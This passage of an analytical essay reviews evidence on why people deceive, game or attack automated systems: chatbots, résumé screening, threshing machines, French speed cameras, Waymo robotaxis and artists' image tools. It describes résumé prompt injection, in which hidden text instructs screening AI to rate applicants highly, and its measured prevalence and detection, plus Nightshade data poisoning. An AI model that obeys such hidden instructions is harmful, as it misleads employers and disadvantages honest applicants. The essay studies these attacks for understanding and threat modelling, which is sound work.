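| 4. Expired coupon | 212 | 3.83 | 2.41 | 4.47 | 5.42 |

Imagined discrimination raised dishonest intentions in all four experiments, by 0.77 to 1.50 points. In Espartel and colleagues' studies, replacing a human with an AI raised them by 0.48 to 0.67 points on a scale of the same length. The comparison is loose because the countries and temptations differ, but it doesn't suggest that weak guilt towards machines matters more than a grievance. On average, participants who imagined discrimination still leaned towards honesty, scoring below the midpoint of 4.

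People who believe in returning harm for harm reacted more strongly to the discrimination, which is consistent with retaliation. But Sun and colleagues attribute most of the effect to lower expected guilt, which by their analysis accounts for 72% of it in the first experiment and 58% in the third. If they are right, unfair treatment mainly weakens people's inhibitions, and the wish to hit back could explain at most the rest of the effect.

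The guilt analysis is the weakest part of the study. In the first experiment, people rated their guilt after stating their intention, and the two answers correlated at −0.90. Someone who has just said they would keep the money has a reason to play down their guilt, so both answers may measure the same decision.

Sun and colleagues also report that anger did not explain the effect, but their design could hardly have detected it if it did. They say they asked questions about anger only in the group that imagined discrimination. In the third experiment, anger correlated at 0.98 with being in that group, so its effect is almost impossible to separate from that of the discrimination. Some figures in the same correlation table are also inconsistent with each other. Resentment therefore remains a possible explanation.

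All four experiments used written scenarios, so nobody kept any money or risked being caught. One story about unfair treatment may have signalled to participants that the researchers expected revenge. The results also concern discrimination by an algorithm, so they don't show how people respond when an algorithm treats them fairly but they had no say in its use.

The experiments also lacked a group that imagined discrimination by a human. Sun and colleagues review earlier research which found that people feel less anger and less desire to punish when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. They also cite a study in which customers excluded from a service were more likely to behave unethically towards human staff than towards AI, although customers who were included behaved worse towards the AI. Machines may therefore weaken two terms in the accounting rule, because people feel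 less guilty about cheating a machine but may also get less satisfaction from retaliating against it.

### Aggression after a failure

Abuse has more to do with customers' expectations than with guilt. Yu-Shan Huang and Paula Dootson studied how customers react when a chatbot fails, depending on when the company tells them they can get help from a person. According to QUT, the Australian university where Dootson works, customers who were told only after the bot had failed were more likely to have an emotional reaction that can lead to aggression.

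Customers in both conditions could reach a human, so the experiment did not compare forced with chosen use. But customers who learn late that they can reach a human may think the bot is their only option until it fails, which is similar to having it temporarily imposed on them. They may then feel that the company wasted their time by hiding a better option. This could plausibly cause resentment, but frustration at the wasted time could produce the same outburst.

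The effect reversed among customers who felt highly involved in the service. They reacted more aggressively when the company mentioned the human option early. Dootson suggests that these customers value a relationship with the company, and that they take an early mention to mean it has staff available but does not think they are worth a human's time. If so, offering an alternative can offend people. QUT's account gives no sample sizes or averages, so it's hard to know how far to trust the reversal.

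Other research also points to disappointed expectations. *AI Chatbots*, a conference paper on failures in online shops, reports that when bots gave inappropriate responses, customers were more aggressive towards a very humanlike bot than a less humanlike one. When the outcome itself failed, such as when a payment did not go through, aggression was high towards both. The gap between what customers expected and what they got fully explained the effect. *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) found that humanlike chatbots can backfire with customers who are already angry, and that lowering expectations beforehand softens the reaction.

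Humanlike features therefore seem to have opposite effects on deception and abuse. In Kim and colleagues' studies they made people more honest, but after a failure they can make people more aggressive. If resentment of imposed bots caused both kinds of misconduct, we would expect humanlike features to affect both in the same direction.

Abuse is often not adversarial use, since swearing at a bot rarely makes it fail and the customer may not intend it to. *When chatbots fail* (Zhang, Liang and Wu, 2024) found that people let down by chatbots felt anger, frustration, betrayal and defeat. Betrayal in particular implies a sense of having been wronged. Yet the four ways of coping that the study identified did not include sabotage. People sought support by expressing their feelings, tried to deal with the problem, accepted it or withdrew.

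### Forced and chosen use

The evidence lacks a comparison between customers who must use a bot and customers who choose the same bot. Two papers come close. *Interruptions during a service encounter* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2021) proposed that a chatbot's failure triggers reactance and that giving customers a choice reduces the damage to their opinion of the service. Two laboratory experiments supported this. *Artificial intelligence and the new forms of interaction* compared shopping assistants that start automatically with ones that the customer starts, in two studies with 400 participants in total. It reported more reactance to assistants that looked less human, and examined the effects on how difficult people found their choice. Neither paper tested whether people without a choice would try to deceive or damage the bot.

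Researchers could combine the existing designs to find out. They would ask people whether they preferred a bot or a human for a simple request. Of those who preferred the bot, half would get it as their own choice, and half would hear that the company offered nothing else. Both halves would use the same bot, with the same waits, and receive a small overpayment by mistake. Weak guilt towards machines would affect both halves equally, so if those without a choice kept the money more often, imposition would be the likely reason. The test would probably understate the effect because it would leave out the people who most dislike bots.

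Attacks on live service bots would be more direct evidence if someone had recorded the attackers' motives, but none of these studies documents such a case. A transcript of a customer talking a bot into promising an absurd refund isn't enough to establish the motive, because an angry, greedy or bored customer could type the same words. The customer's later behavior is better evidence. A customer who claims the refund probably wanted the money, while one who only posts the exchange online may have wanted to embarrass the company or make people laugh.

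## Why job applicants game automated screening

Job applicants can gain far more by fooling a machine than most customers can, and they have few ways to avoid automated screening. About 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank résumés, according to a World Economic Forum figure quoted in The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). Some applicants hide text in their résumés that software reads but people don't see. Most of this text is extra skills or keywords, and a small part is instructions for the AI to rate the applicant highly.

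Hidden text stays in the file, so researchers can count it and compare the count with what applicants admit.

### Admissions and measurements

In *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, 41% of US job seekers admitted using hidden text to get past AI filters. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup told reporters it found hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with AI. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found it in about 1% of real résumés. Greenhouse has also examined résumés and estimates the rate at 1%, according to The Star.

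| Source | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenhouse, survey | People who admitted using hidden text | 41% of 1,200 |
| ManpowerGroup | Résumés with hidden text, among those it scanned with AI | About 10% |
| Greenhouse, résumés | Résumés with a trick, first half of 2025 | About 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with text that someone seemed to have hidden on purpose | About 1% of 196,682 |

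Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. The recruitment software company hireEZ gave them two sets of résumés with personal details removed. One set came from a product that matches applicants to jobs, and the other from systems that employers use to track applications.

| Set | Résumés | Period | Flagged | Flagged résumés that instructed the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching product | 83,277 | July 2024 to November 2025 | 993 (1.19%) | 9.5% |
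| Tracking systems | 113,405 | July 2019 to December 2025 | 1,037 (0.91%) | 4.3% |

Their detector first looked for text that readers could hardly see, then used a language model to judge whether someone had hidden it to influence screening. To check the results, the team ran a second detector on 62,029 of the résumés and read samples by hand. In those samples, all 100 résumés flagged by both detectors contained a real attempt, as did 60 of the 100 flagged only by the main detector. The team estimated that 86% of the main detector's flags were correct. The false alarms included decorative text and fragments left by document conversion.

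Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss some cases, but it also flags some résumés wrongly. Removing those false alarms would cut the 2,030 flagged résumés to about 1,750, or 0.9% of the total. The team also read 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, up to about 3% of the passed résumés could still contain hidden text, so the true share could be as high as 4%, although nothing in the study suggests that it is.

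More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords, qualifications or experience with no instruction to the AI. Instructions appeared in only about one in 900 résumés from the matching product and one in 2,500 from the tracking systems. Most applicants with flagged résumés were therefore trying to look better qualified, not to control the software.

In the tracking systems, the flagged share of résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. But the share in the matching product fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% over those months, so the rise must be in the number of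 such résumés, which implies that the total number of résumés grew about tenfold.

Surveys showed that anger about AI rose after late 2024, while the share of résumés with hidden text fell. This is some evidence against resentment being the main reason applicants hide text, though better detection could have deterred applicants who were just as angry.

### What could close the gap

Dodds (2025), in *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?*, reports that ManpowerGroup's 10% figure covers only résumés scanned with the firm's new AI system, and that the rate across all résumés is probably a "single digit percentage". The 10% figure also seems to count any hidden text, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude accidents. ManpowerGroup's Max Leaming told Dodds that recruiters or résumé services may add the text. One of Zhang's co-authors told Kingery that some applicants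 may also have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text.

The 41% is a share of people and the 1% is a share of résumés, so both figures could be right if people hide text in only a few of their applications. One graduate told The Star that she had applied for about 60 jobs with a normal résumé and then about 30 with hidden instructions. If the 41% applied for as many jobs as other people and hid text in a third of their applications, as she did, about 14% of résumés would contain hidden text. For the share to be only 1%, they would have to hide text in about one application in 41, which seems unlikely because an altered résumé is easy to reuse.

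The populations also differ. Greenhouse surveyed US job seekers in 2025, while Zhang and colleagues included older résumés and applicants from other continents. But the share they found was slightly lower in North America than in Europe or Asia, and the figure for recent résumés alone is still near 1%. Undetected cases can't account for the whole gap either, since even a true rate of 4% would be far below what the survey implies.

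The largest problem is probably the accuracy of the survey answers. Gartner (2025) reports that only 39% of 3,290 candidates surveyed in late 2024 had used AI at all during the application process. It would be surprising if, a year later, a larger share had hidden text to fool automated screening. Some of Greenhouse's respondents may have thought the question covered ordinary tailoring, such as visibly repeating words from the job advertisement, and others may have answered carelessly.

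Greenhouse also reports that 22% of US hiring managers had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés. This is consistent with 1% of résumés containing hidden prompts, because a manager who reads 25 résumés would then have a 22% chance of receiving at least one, and most managers read many more than that.

### Gain without a grievance

Personal gain is enough to explain why someone would hide keywords in a résumé. Applicants were already doing it in 2019, before employers adopted language models, when conventional software searched résumés for keywords. Zhang and colleagues found above-average rates of hidden keywords among both entry-level and executive applicants, which they suggest may be due to competition for first jobs and the high stakes of executive moves.

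It is less clear whether the trick works. The graduate got one interview from her first 60 applications and six from the next 30, but this is one person's account, and the increase could be due to luck or timing rather than the hidden text. Leaming told Dodds that the odds of success were now "incredibly slim". Zhang and colleagues had no data on hiring outcomes and chose not to test the trick on live systems.

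An applicant can find gaming the screening worth trying even when it probably won't work. Some recruiters reject anyone they catch, but a person who gets one interview in 60 applications already expects to be rejected. Getting caught does that person little harm unless the employer keeps a record or tells others.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models gaming without including resentment. An applicant whose true quality is x can report a higher quality r at a cost that depends on (r − x)/θ, where θ is the applicant's skill at manipulation. A tool that doubles θ therefore lets an applicant exaggerate twice as much for the same cost. In the model, the total benefit to applicants is fixed because gaming changes who gets the places but not how many there are, so the cost of gaming is a loss to applicants as a group.

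A simple example shows how this can trap them. Suppose two equally qualified people compete for a job worth 10 units to each, and gaming costs 1 unit. If both are honest or both game, each has a 50% chance. If only one games, that person's chance rises to 80%. An applicant's average payoff is then:

| | Rival stays honest | Rival games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant stays honest | 5 | 2 |
| Applicant games | 7 | 4 |

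An applicant gains 2 units by gaming the screening, whatever the rival does. But if both do it, each ends up with 4 units instead of the 5 they could have had if neither did. As with the rankings of AI use at work, neither needs a grievance to game the screening. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, describes a similar trap in the wider use of AI, where applicants use it to send more applications and employers use it to filter them out. He says "the collective result is worse for everyone".

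The example predicts far more gaming than researchers have measured, so something must hold most applicants back. They may not know the trick, may doubt that it works or may think it is wrong. In the example, an applicant would stay honest if their reluctance to game the screening were worth more than 2 units. Applicants would also stay honest if the employer caught and rejected more than a quarter of those who gamed it, because honesty would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

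Applicants may also feel less guilty about cheating if they think they are only keeping up with rivals. If so, a widely reported figure of 41% could encourage gaming even though the true figure is much lower.

### Levelling the field

Applicants often defend gaming automated screening as fair. Greenhouse says US job seekers see their use of AI as "leveling the playing field". Fame Razak, a London consultant who added hidden instructions to his résumé, told The Star: "If it’s OK for them, then surely it’s OK for me." He was arguing that employers who let software read applications have lost the right to object when applicants write for the software, which is close to a judgement about legitimacy.

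The argument could also be an excuse. Another applicant, Tom Oliver, told The Star that he saw the idea on TikTok and immediately added it to his résumé. He saw "nothing wrong" with it because he just needed a first chance to reach a human. In his account, opportunity seems to have mattered more than anger. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), which used participant interviews and Reddit comments to study AI interviews, also found people treating the process as a game, including one participant who prepared for an AI interview "like a hackathon".

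Blind and low-vision applicants have a more specific complaint, that screening filters are biased against them. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) found that they used AI to work out what the software might reward, then tailored their applications to get past it. If they were qualified and described real skills, this was not gaming in the sense used here.

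Hidden text is also a poor way to retaliate against a particular employer. An applicant may send the same résumé to dozens of companies, including some that don't use AI to screen, and the text is meant to win an interview, which doesn't punish the company. The people Dodds mentions who claim to have made recruiting bots send them a recipe for flan are more likely to have been retaliating or simply making mischief, since they gained amusement and perhaps an audience, but no job.

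### What applicants consider fair

Many applicants think automated hiring is unfair. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, combined 73 samples totalling 24,578 people and linked algorithmic decisions to lower ratings of fairness and trust. *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* found across four studies that people rated such hiring as less fair even when it favoured them, so disappointment with the outcome can't be the whole explanation. But in an experiment with nearly 250 people, described in the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, fairness ratings did not seem to depend on whether an algorithm or a manager had made the decision.

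Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether applicants care about anything besides accuracy. They asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems whose features varied at random. Respondents were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human was involved in the decision, and 28.5 points more likely if it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants rather than 30%. The right to have a human review a rejection added 16 points, and the option of a human evaluation from the start added 13.

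Applicants did not value human review more when the system made more mistakes, as they should have if they valued it only for correcting them. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may value fair procedure partly for its own sake, but note that applicants may also doubt that a review would work at a company that makes many errors.

Wang and colleagues measured perceived legitimacy separately from willingness to apply, and 7.8% of respondents doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it. These applicants are the most likely to game a system out of grievance, but they were not asked about gaming.

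### Do people lie more to an AI interviewer?

Two studies of recorded job interviews measured deception more directly and found less of it when AI evaluation was used or expected. In *Is anybody listening?* (Langer, König and Hemsing, 2020), 124 people, mostly German students, answered questions in a mock interview. Those who expected software to evaluate them reported less deception than those who expected a human. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews*, a field study of 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers, also found that interviewees made up less when AI assisted the assessment.

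Akshat Lakhiwal and three colleagues found the opposite in *From Opacity to Transparency*. They told people, at random, that a human, an AI, or an AI whose criteria were explained would evaluate their video interview. Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about their own behavior, such as that they had invented accomplishments. The team then repeated the test with people applying for a real two-hour job that paid $50.

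| Deception compared with a human evaluator (1–7 scale) | AI, no explanation | AI, criteria explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mock interview (466 people) | +0.45 | −0.06 |
| Interview for the paid job (398 people) | +0.42 | +0.08 |

The increases are statistically significant only among people who faced the AI without an explanation, and they are modest. The average score in the paid-job interviews was 1.51, which means most people reported making up little or nothing. But independent evaluators, who compared each interview with a writing sample from the same person, also saw more exaggeration among those who faced the unexplained AI.

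Telling applicants what the AI looks for reduced deception, even though it should make the right answers easier to fake, so simple self-interest doesn't explain this pattern well. According to the appendix to *From Opacity to Transparency*, tripling the performance bonus from $4 to $12 didn't increase deception either, although the extra $8 is very little compared with what a job is worth. Weak guilt towards machines can't explain why the explanation reduced deception, since applicants who got no explanation also faced a machine.

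The findings could reflect resentment, because giving reasons is part of fair treatment, but uncertainty explains them at least as well. The unexplained AI made people more stressed, and the explanation removed most of that stress. The researchers didn't measure resentment, so they can't tell it apart from uncertainty. In the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, participants defended embellishment as necessary in an unpredictable environment. An applicant who doesn't know what the evaluator wants may try everything without feeling wronged.

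The conflicting results may depend on what people think the AI can do. Langer's participants gave shorter answers and felt they had fewer opportunities to perform, so they may have seen less point in embellishing. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical when evaluated* (2026) describes research suggesting that applicants present themselves as more analytical to AI because they assume it values logic. Applicants who do this are trying to please the evaluator, whether or not they accept its right to judge them.

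### Separating grievance from gain

An employer could test whether grievance drives gaming by giving some applicants, but not others, a right to human review. But that right would also change how much applicants gain from gaming. A qualified applicant who can appeal to a person has less need to trick the software, and a person may be more likely to spot the trick. Either effect could explain a drop in gaming, even if grievance played no part.

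A better test would offer every rejected applicant a second review on request. Before anyone applied, the employer would tell half of the applicants that a person would do this review and the other half that a second program would. Both groups would get the same figures for how many rejections the review reverses and how many tricks it catches. The job, the pay and the number of places would also be the same for both groups. To measure the effect of how much applicants stand to gain, the employer would offer more pay for the same work in half of the vacancies.

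Researchers would first ask applicants whether the employer had the right to screen by software and, separately, how accurate they thought the software was. The researchers would then check the applications for hidden text and false claims. If grievance matters, applicants with a right to human review should game the screening less, especially those who had questioned the employer's right to use software. If only gain matters, higher pay should increase gaming, and it should make no difference whether the reviewer is a person or software.

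The trial would have to be large because hidden text is so rare. Detecting a fall from 1% of applicants to 0.8% would take about 35,000 people in each group. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a trial of that size in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigning 70,000 real applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. But many applicants would upload a résumé they had already prepared for other employers, so a new promise of human review could not change its contents. Researchers could see more clearly how applicants respond to an employer's treatment if applicants wrote new answers to that employer's questions, with claims the researchers could verify.

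## Attacks by people who never chose the technology

A pedestrian who damages a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) gains nothing practical from it, such as a refund, a job interview or an easier shift. Bystanders like this neither use the system nor work for its operator, but they often can't avoid it, since the only sure way to keep clear of a city's robotaxis is to stay off its streets. Because they gain so little from an attack, it should be easier to detect when a grievance is the motive. But some people attack machines because they enjoy breaking things, and others attack whatever machine is nearby because they are angry with someone else.

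The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) suggests why bystanders might turn to attacks. People who are unhappy with a firm or a state can use *exit*, which means leaving, or *voice*, which means trying to change it, for example by complaining or voting. A customer who hates one shop's bot can go to another shop, but someone who hates the cameras on the only road to work can't easily avoid them, and may find that nobody with the power to remove them is listening. If neither exit nor voice works, disruption may be the only response left. The same grievance should lead to more attacks where people have fewer alternatives and less say.

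### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites broke knitting frames and other machinery. Many of the frames were a long-established type, and the workers objected to employers using them to cut wages and make shoddy goods. Their objection was close to a judgement that this use was illegitimate, but they also had wages to protect.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) studies a later wave of machine-breaking that left enough records to measure. The "Captain Swing" riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. The rioters were farm workers and local craftsmen. Many had their own income at stake, but farmers decided whether to buy the threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from its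 husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed fewer workers.

Caprettini and Voth located the machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, then added machines listed in agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 26.1% in those with a recorded machine and 13.6% in the others.

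That difference doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers seemed likely to revolt, which would hide part of the effect, or some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the soil as a natural experiment. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so they were less likely to have a machine there. Clay had no other obvious way of reducing unrest, and parishes with more of it had seen about as much unrest before 1830 as the rest.

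After adjustment for other differences, parishes entirely on heavy soil had on average 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than parishes with no heavy soil. If heavy soil affected riots only through the machines, each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots (0.214 ÷ 0.033).

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. At 6.5 riots each, the roughly 600 machines in the records would account for some 3,900 riots, more than took place. The margin of error is also wide, from about 3 to 10 riots per machine. And the records missed many machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned a thresher in only 36 of those parishes. Each recorded machine therefore represents several real ones, so a single machine's effect must have been much smaller than 6.5 riots.

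The study also tests the exit half of Hirschman's idea. In parishes closer to a manufacturing centre, where labourers could more easily find other work, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in remote ones. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept cows or sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use on parts of the sample.

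Private gain could explain both patterns, but it doesn't alone explain why so many people joined the riots. A labourer with no other income has more to gain by stopping a machine, whether or not he thinks the farmer has a right to it. But if his neighbours drove the machines out, he would have kept his threshing work even if he had stayed at home. Those who took part risked severe punishment, and courts passed 252 death sentences after the riots. Anger, loyalty or pressure from neighbours might explain why they joined in.

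Machines were only one cause of the unrest. In an article by the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, in which someone will always throw a match but "the forest has to be dry". A poor harvest and news of revolutions abroad also contributed. The discussion-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, but the published article doesn't repeat that claim.

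### Speed cameras in France

A speed camera is simpler than most AI, but it is an automated system that judges drivers who never agreed to it. In 2018, the French government lowered the speed limit from 90 to 80 km/h on two-way roads without a central barrier. The new limit was unpopular and was enforced by existing cameras, which allows a before-and-after comparison.

According to the French Senate's budget report, *Rapport général* (de Montgolfier and Gabouty, 2019), damage to cameras rose as soon as the government announced the lower speed limit, but most of it was minor. People destroyed many more cameras after the limit took effect on 1 July 2018, and especially after the "yellow vest" protests began in November. The first half of 2019 already had two-thirds as many attacks as the whole of 2018.

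In its reply to *Dégradations des radars automatiques*, a written question from a member of parliament (Gouttefarde, 2018), the interior ministry reported 24,160 cases of light damage, 1,948 heavily vandalised cameras and 1,663 destroyed ones between January 2017 and January 2021. At the peak, from November 2018 to March 2019, people destroyed nearly a quarter of all fixed cameras. A separate ministerial answer, published by the Assemblée nationale, corrected a claim that vandals had damaged or destroyed 75% of the cameras. The ministry put the share destroyed at 25% and said that 83% of the damage was graffiti, which crews cleaned off within three days.

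The shift from graffiti to destruction is some of the best evidence that people try harder as a grievance deepens, although different people may have been responsible at each stage. The cameras worked as they had before, so poor accuracy can't explain the shift. Private gain could explain some of the rise in July, since drivers who kept to their old speed now risked more fines, but it is a poor explanation for November, when the limit stayed the same. By then people were angrier at the government, whose fuel taxes had set off the protests. Large protests may also have made police less likely to catch anyone.

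Which cameras disappeared is informative too. De Montgolfier and Gabouty give these totals:

| Type of camera | 2018 | 1 September 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard fixed speed cameras | 1,989 | 1,453 |
| Speed cameras that tell lorries from cars | 409 | 409 |
| Average-speed cameras | 101 | 100 |
| Red-light cameras | 685 | 676 |

The number of red-light cameras hardly declined, which suggests that people weren't just smashing any roadside equipment. But the numbers of two other kinds of speed camera hardly declined either, so location, ease of access or the speed of repairs may have mattered as much as what a camera enforced.

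By 2022, damage had fallen close to its 2016 level, according to the ministry's reply to another member of parliament's question, *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars* (Lelouis, 2023). The fall doesn't show that drivers had come to accept the cameras, because the protests had faded by then and the ministry had replaced destroyed cameras with models that are harder to reach. The problem has since returned, and The Connexion's *Drop in French radar fine income in 2024 after damage to cameras* links a loss of revenue to new attacks.

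The financial harm is well documented. The share of cameras in working order fell from 88% in 2018 to 75% in 2019, and de Montgolfier and Gabouty report that income from standard camera fines was on course to be €600 million in 2019, down from €824 million in 2017. The effect on deaths is less certain. *Accidentalité routière 2018* (2019), by the national road-safety observatory (ONISR), names camera vandalism and the weather as two factors that made road deaths worse, but does not estimate their effects separately. ONISR estimated that in the first four months of 2019 there were 38 fewer deaths than the recent average on the rural roads where the new limit applied, and 45 more on the rest of the network.

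### Why people attack robotaxis

French drivers had a clear dispute with the state. People who attack robotaxis have more mixed motives, which reports often group together as rage against AI. The best-documented target is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The most famous attacks took place in June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against federal immigration raids. *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) reports that people damaged at least six Waymos and set some of them on fire. Their main quarrel was with the government. They also vandalised rental scooters, which had nothing to do with AI, and Mathews found it unclear whether they had singled out the Waymos.

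Surveillance may have given some protesters a grievance against the cars themselves. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica shooting is the latest violent incident involving Waymo’s vehicles* reports that some saw the cars as "surveillance cameras on wheels" that could help the police. Los Angeles police have acknowledged using Waymo footage to solve unrelated crimes. A protester could reasonably object to being filmed by a taxi company, but one who was breaking the law also had a selfish reason to destroy the camera.

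A few individuals account for many of the other attacks. OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024) describes a man accused of slashing tyres in San Francisco over three days. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) mentions that prosecutors charged another man there over four incidents in 2025. Denver police link one man to about 30 egg attacks since Waymo began offering rides there in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. If the accusations are right, these three people carried out about 50 attacks. Incidents in a city could therefore rise sharply without any change in what most residents think.

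The Denver case comes closest to the persistent effort that the resentment claim predicts. The man has thrown eggs at Waymo's cars for months and earns nothing from it. His car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to ride-hailing drivers, so he may see Waymo as a threat to his living, but nobody has established his motive. Dirtying a few cars could hardly save a driver's income, so anger or amusement is a more likely motive than gain. The risk to him has also been low so far. The district attorney's office said it didn't believe he had committed a crime because there was no damage, although Waymo says it has had to take cars out of service and pay for cleaning.

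Some attacks in 2026 trapped passengers. In January, a man punched the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco for six minutes while three people sat inside, and shouted at them for "giving money to a robot". SFist, retelling a New York Times report, adds that some onlookers seem to have cheered him on. His words are unusually direct evidence of hostility to the technology, and he blamed the customers as well as the company. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) gives no motive for a similar attack in the city on 9 May, when two men smashed a Waymo's windows and the company's remote staff declined the passenger's request to move the car. Barmann reports that the passenger was stuck for about ten minutes and that police classed the attack only as "malicious mischief".

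Other incidents have little to do with how people feel about robotaxis. SFist also describes five people on electric bikes who surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to open its doors, which sounds more like attempted robbery. The shooting that prompted the Santa Monica Daily Press article wounded two children in a Waymo, but police believe the gunman was targeting the children, whom he had argued with earlier.

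The dispute that best fits Hirschman's idea also took place in Santa Monica. Residents near Waymo's charging sites complained about constant beeping from a fleet of about 56 cars. They couldn't escape the noise without moving house, and some began blocking the cars from entering and leaving. The standoffs lasted through the spring of 2025, and Waymo called the police at least six times. It also asked for a restraining order against one especially active protester, but a judge refused. Yet these residents stood to gain a quiet night. The blockades also overlapped with the complaints to the city, so it isn't clear that people turned to disruption only after officials had failed them.

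City residents may have little say over robotaxis even when their mayor agrees with them. After Waymos blocked streets in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, the city's mayor wrote to the state government to ask for rules. New York's mayor, by contrast, has refused to renew Waymo's licence, according to *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos* (Hong, 2026). If a lack of voice leads to attacks, we would expect fewer in cities that control their own streets, but New York can't be used to test this because it has kept out the robotaxis that people might attack.

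People can cause a lot of disruption without any apparent grievance. In the prank in Hong's headline, Riley Walz organised 50 people to order Waymos to the same San Francisco street at once, and the pile-up led the company to disable rides until the next morning. The prank took planning and cooperation, and it interrupted the service more than most vandalism does. An operator that judged hostility by the effort behind an attack would have ranked it among the most hostile.

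### Are attacks becoming more common?

Reports of attacks on robotaxis have multiplied, but the number of robotaxis has also grown. Waymo operated in a handful of US cities in mid-2025 and in 11 by August 2026. According to Stumpf, it drives about 4 million miles a week without a human driver. If people attacked a robotaxi once per million miles, a company driving 1 million miles a week would suffer 52 attacks a year and one driving 4 million would suffer 208, without anyone having become more hostile.

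The public record lacks the data needed to settle the question. Waymo publishes rates per million miles for crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, but these don't show how often people attack its cars. Federal data don't show this either. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US insurance industry institute IIHS, found that the present system isn't good enough to monitor even crashes continuously if fleets expand on a large scale. News reports and police cases are also incomplete, because journalists pick out dramatic incidents and police don't record every attack.

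A useful count would give the number of attacks per million miles in each city and the number of different people responsible, so that repeated attacks by one person weren't mistaken for widespread hostility. It would also compare robotaxis with human-driven taxis, because people vandalise ordinary cars too, and robotaxis carry cameras that record attacks which might otherwise go unnoticed. If human-driven taxis suffered just as many attacks on the same streets, resentment of AI would explain little.

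### Artists and training data

Artists whose work AI companies collect for training are another kind of bystander, since many never agreed to it and can't withdraw what they have already published. Some now alter their images before posting them, as some workers strip the expertise from documents meant for an AI agent. Researchers at the University of Chicago have released two free programs for doing this, and an artist's choice between them could help to show their motive. Glaze is meant to stop AI from imitating the style of the artist who uses it, so self-protection is enough to explain its use. Nightshade is meant to damage models that train on images without permission, and its makers say they want to make licensing the cheaper option. One artist's altered pictures are unlikely to have much effect on a large model, so an artist who uses Nightshade gets little personal benefit from it.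 That artist probably disputes the companies' right to the work, or hopes that enough others will join in to force the companies to pay.

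## What this means for safety assumptions about users

An artist who posts an image altered with Nightshade can attack a model without using it. A developer will prepare for such people only if its threat model, the description of likely attackers it uses to test its defences, includes them. If the threat model describes the wrong attackers, the defences can pass every test and still fail in use.

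### How AI developers describe attackers

Leading developers mostly sort attackers by what they can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, covers individuals with a basic technical background, teams with millions of dollars, groups backed by powerful states, and malicious employees. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly separates novices from experts. It addresses very large harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. These categories include little about motive, so they have no obvious place for someone whose hostility depends on how a company introduced its AI.

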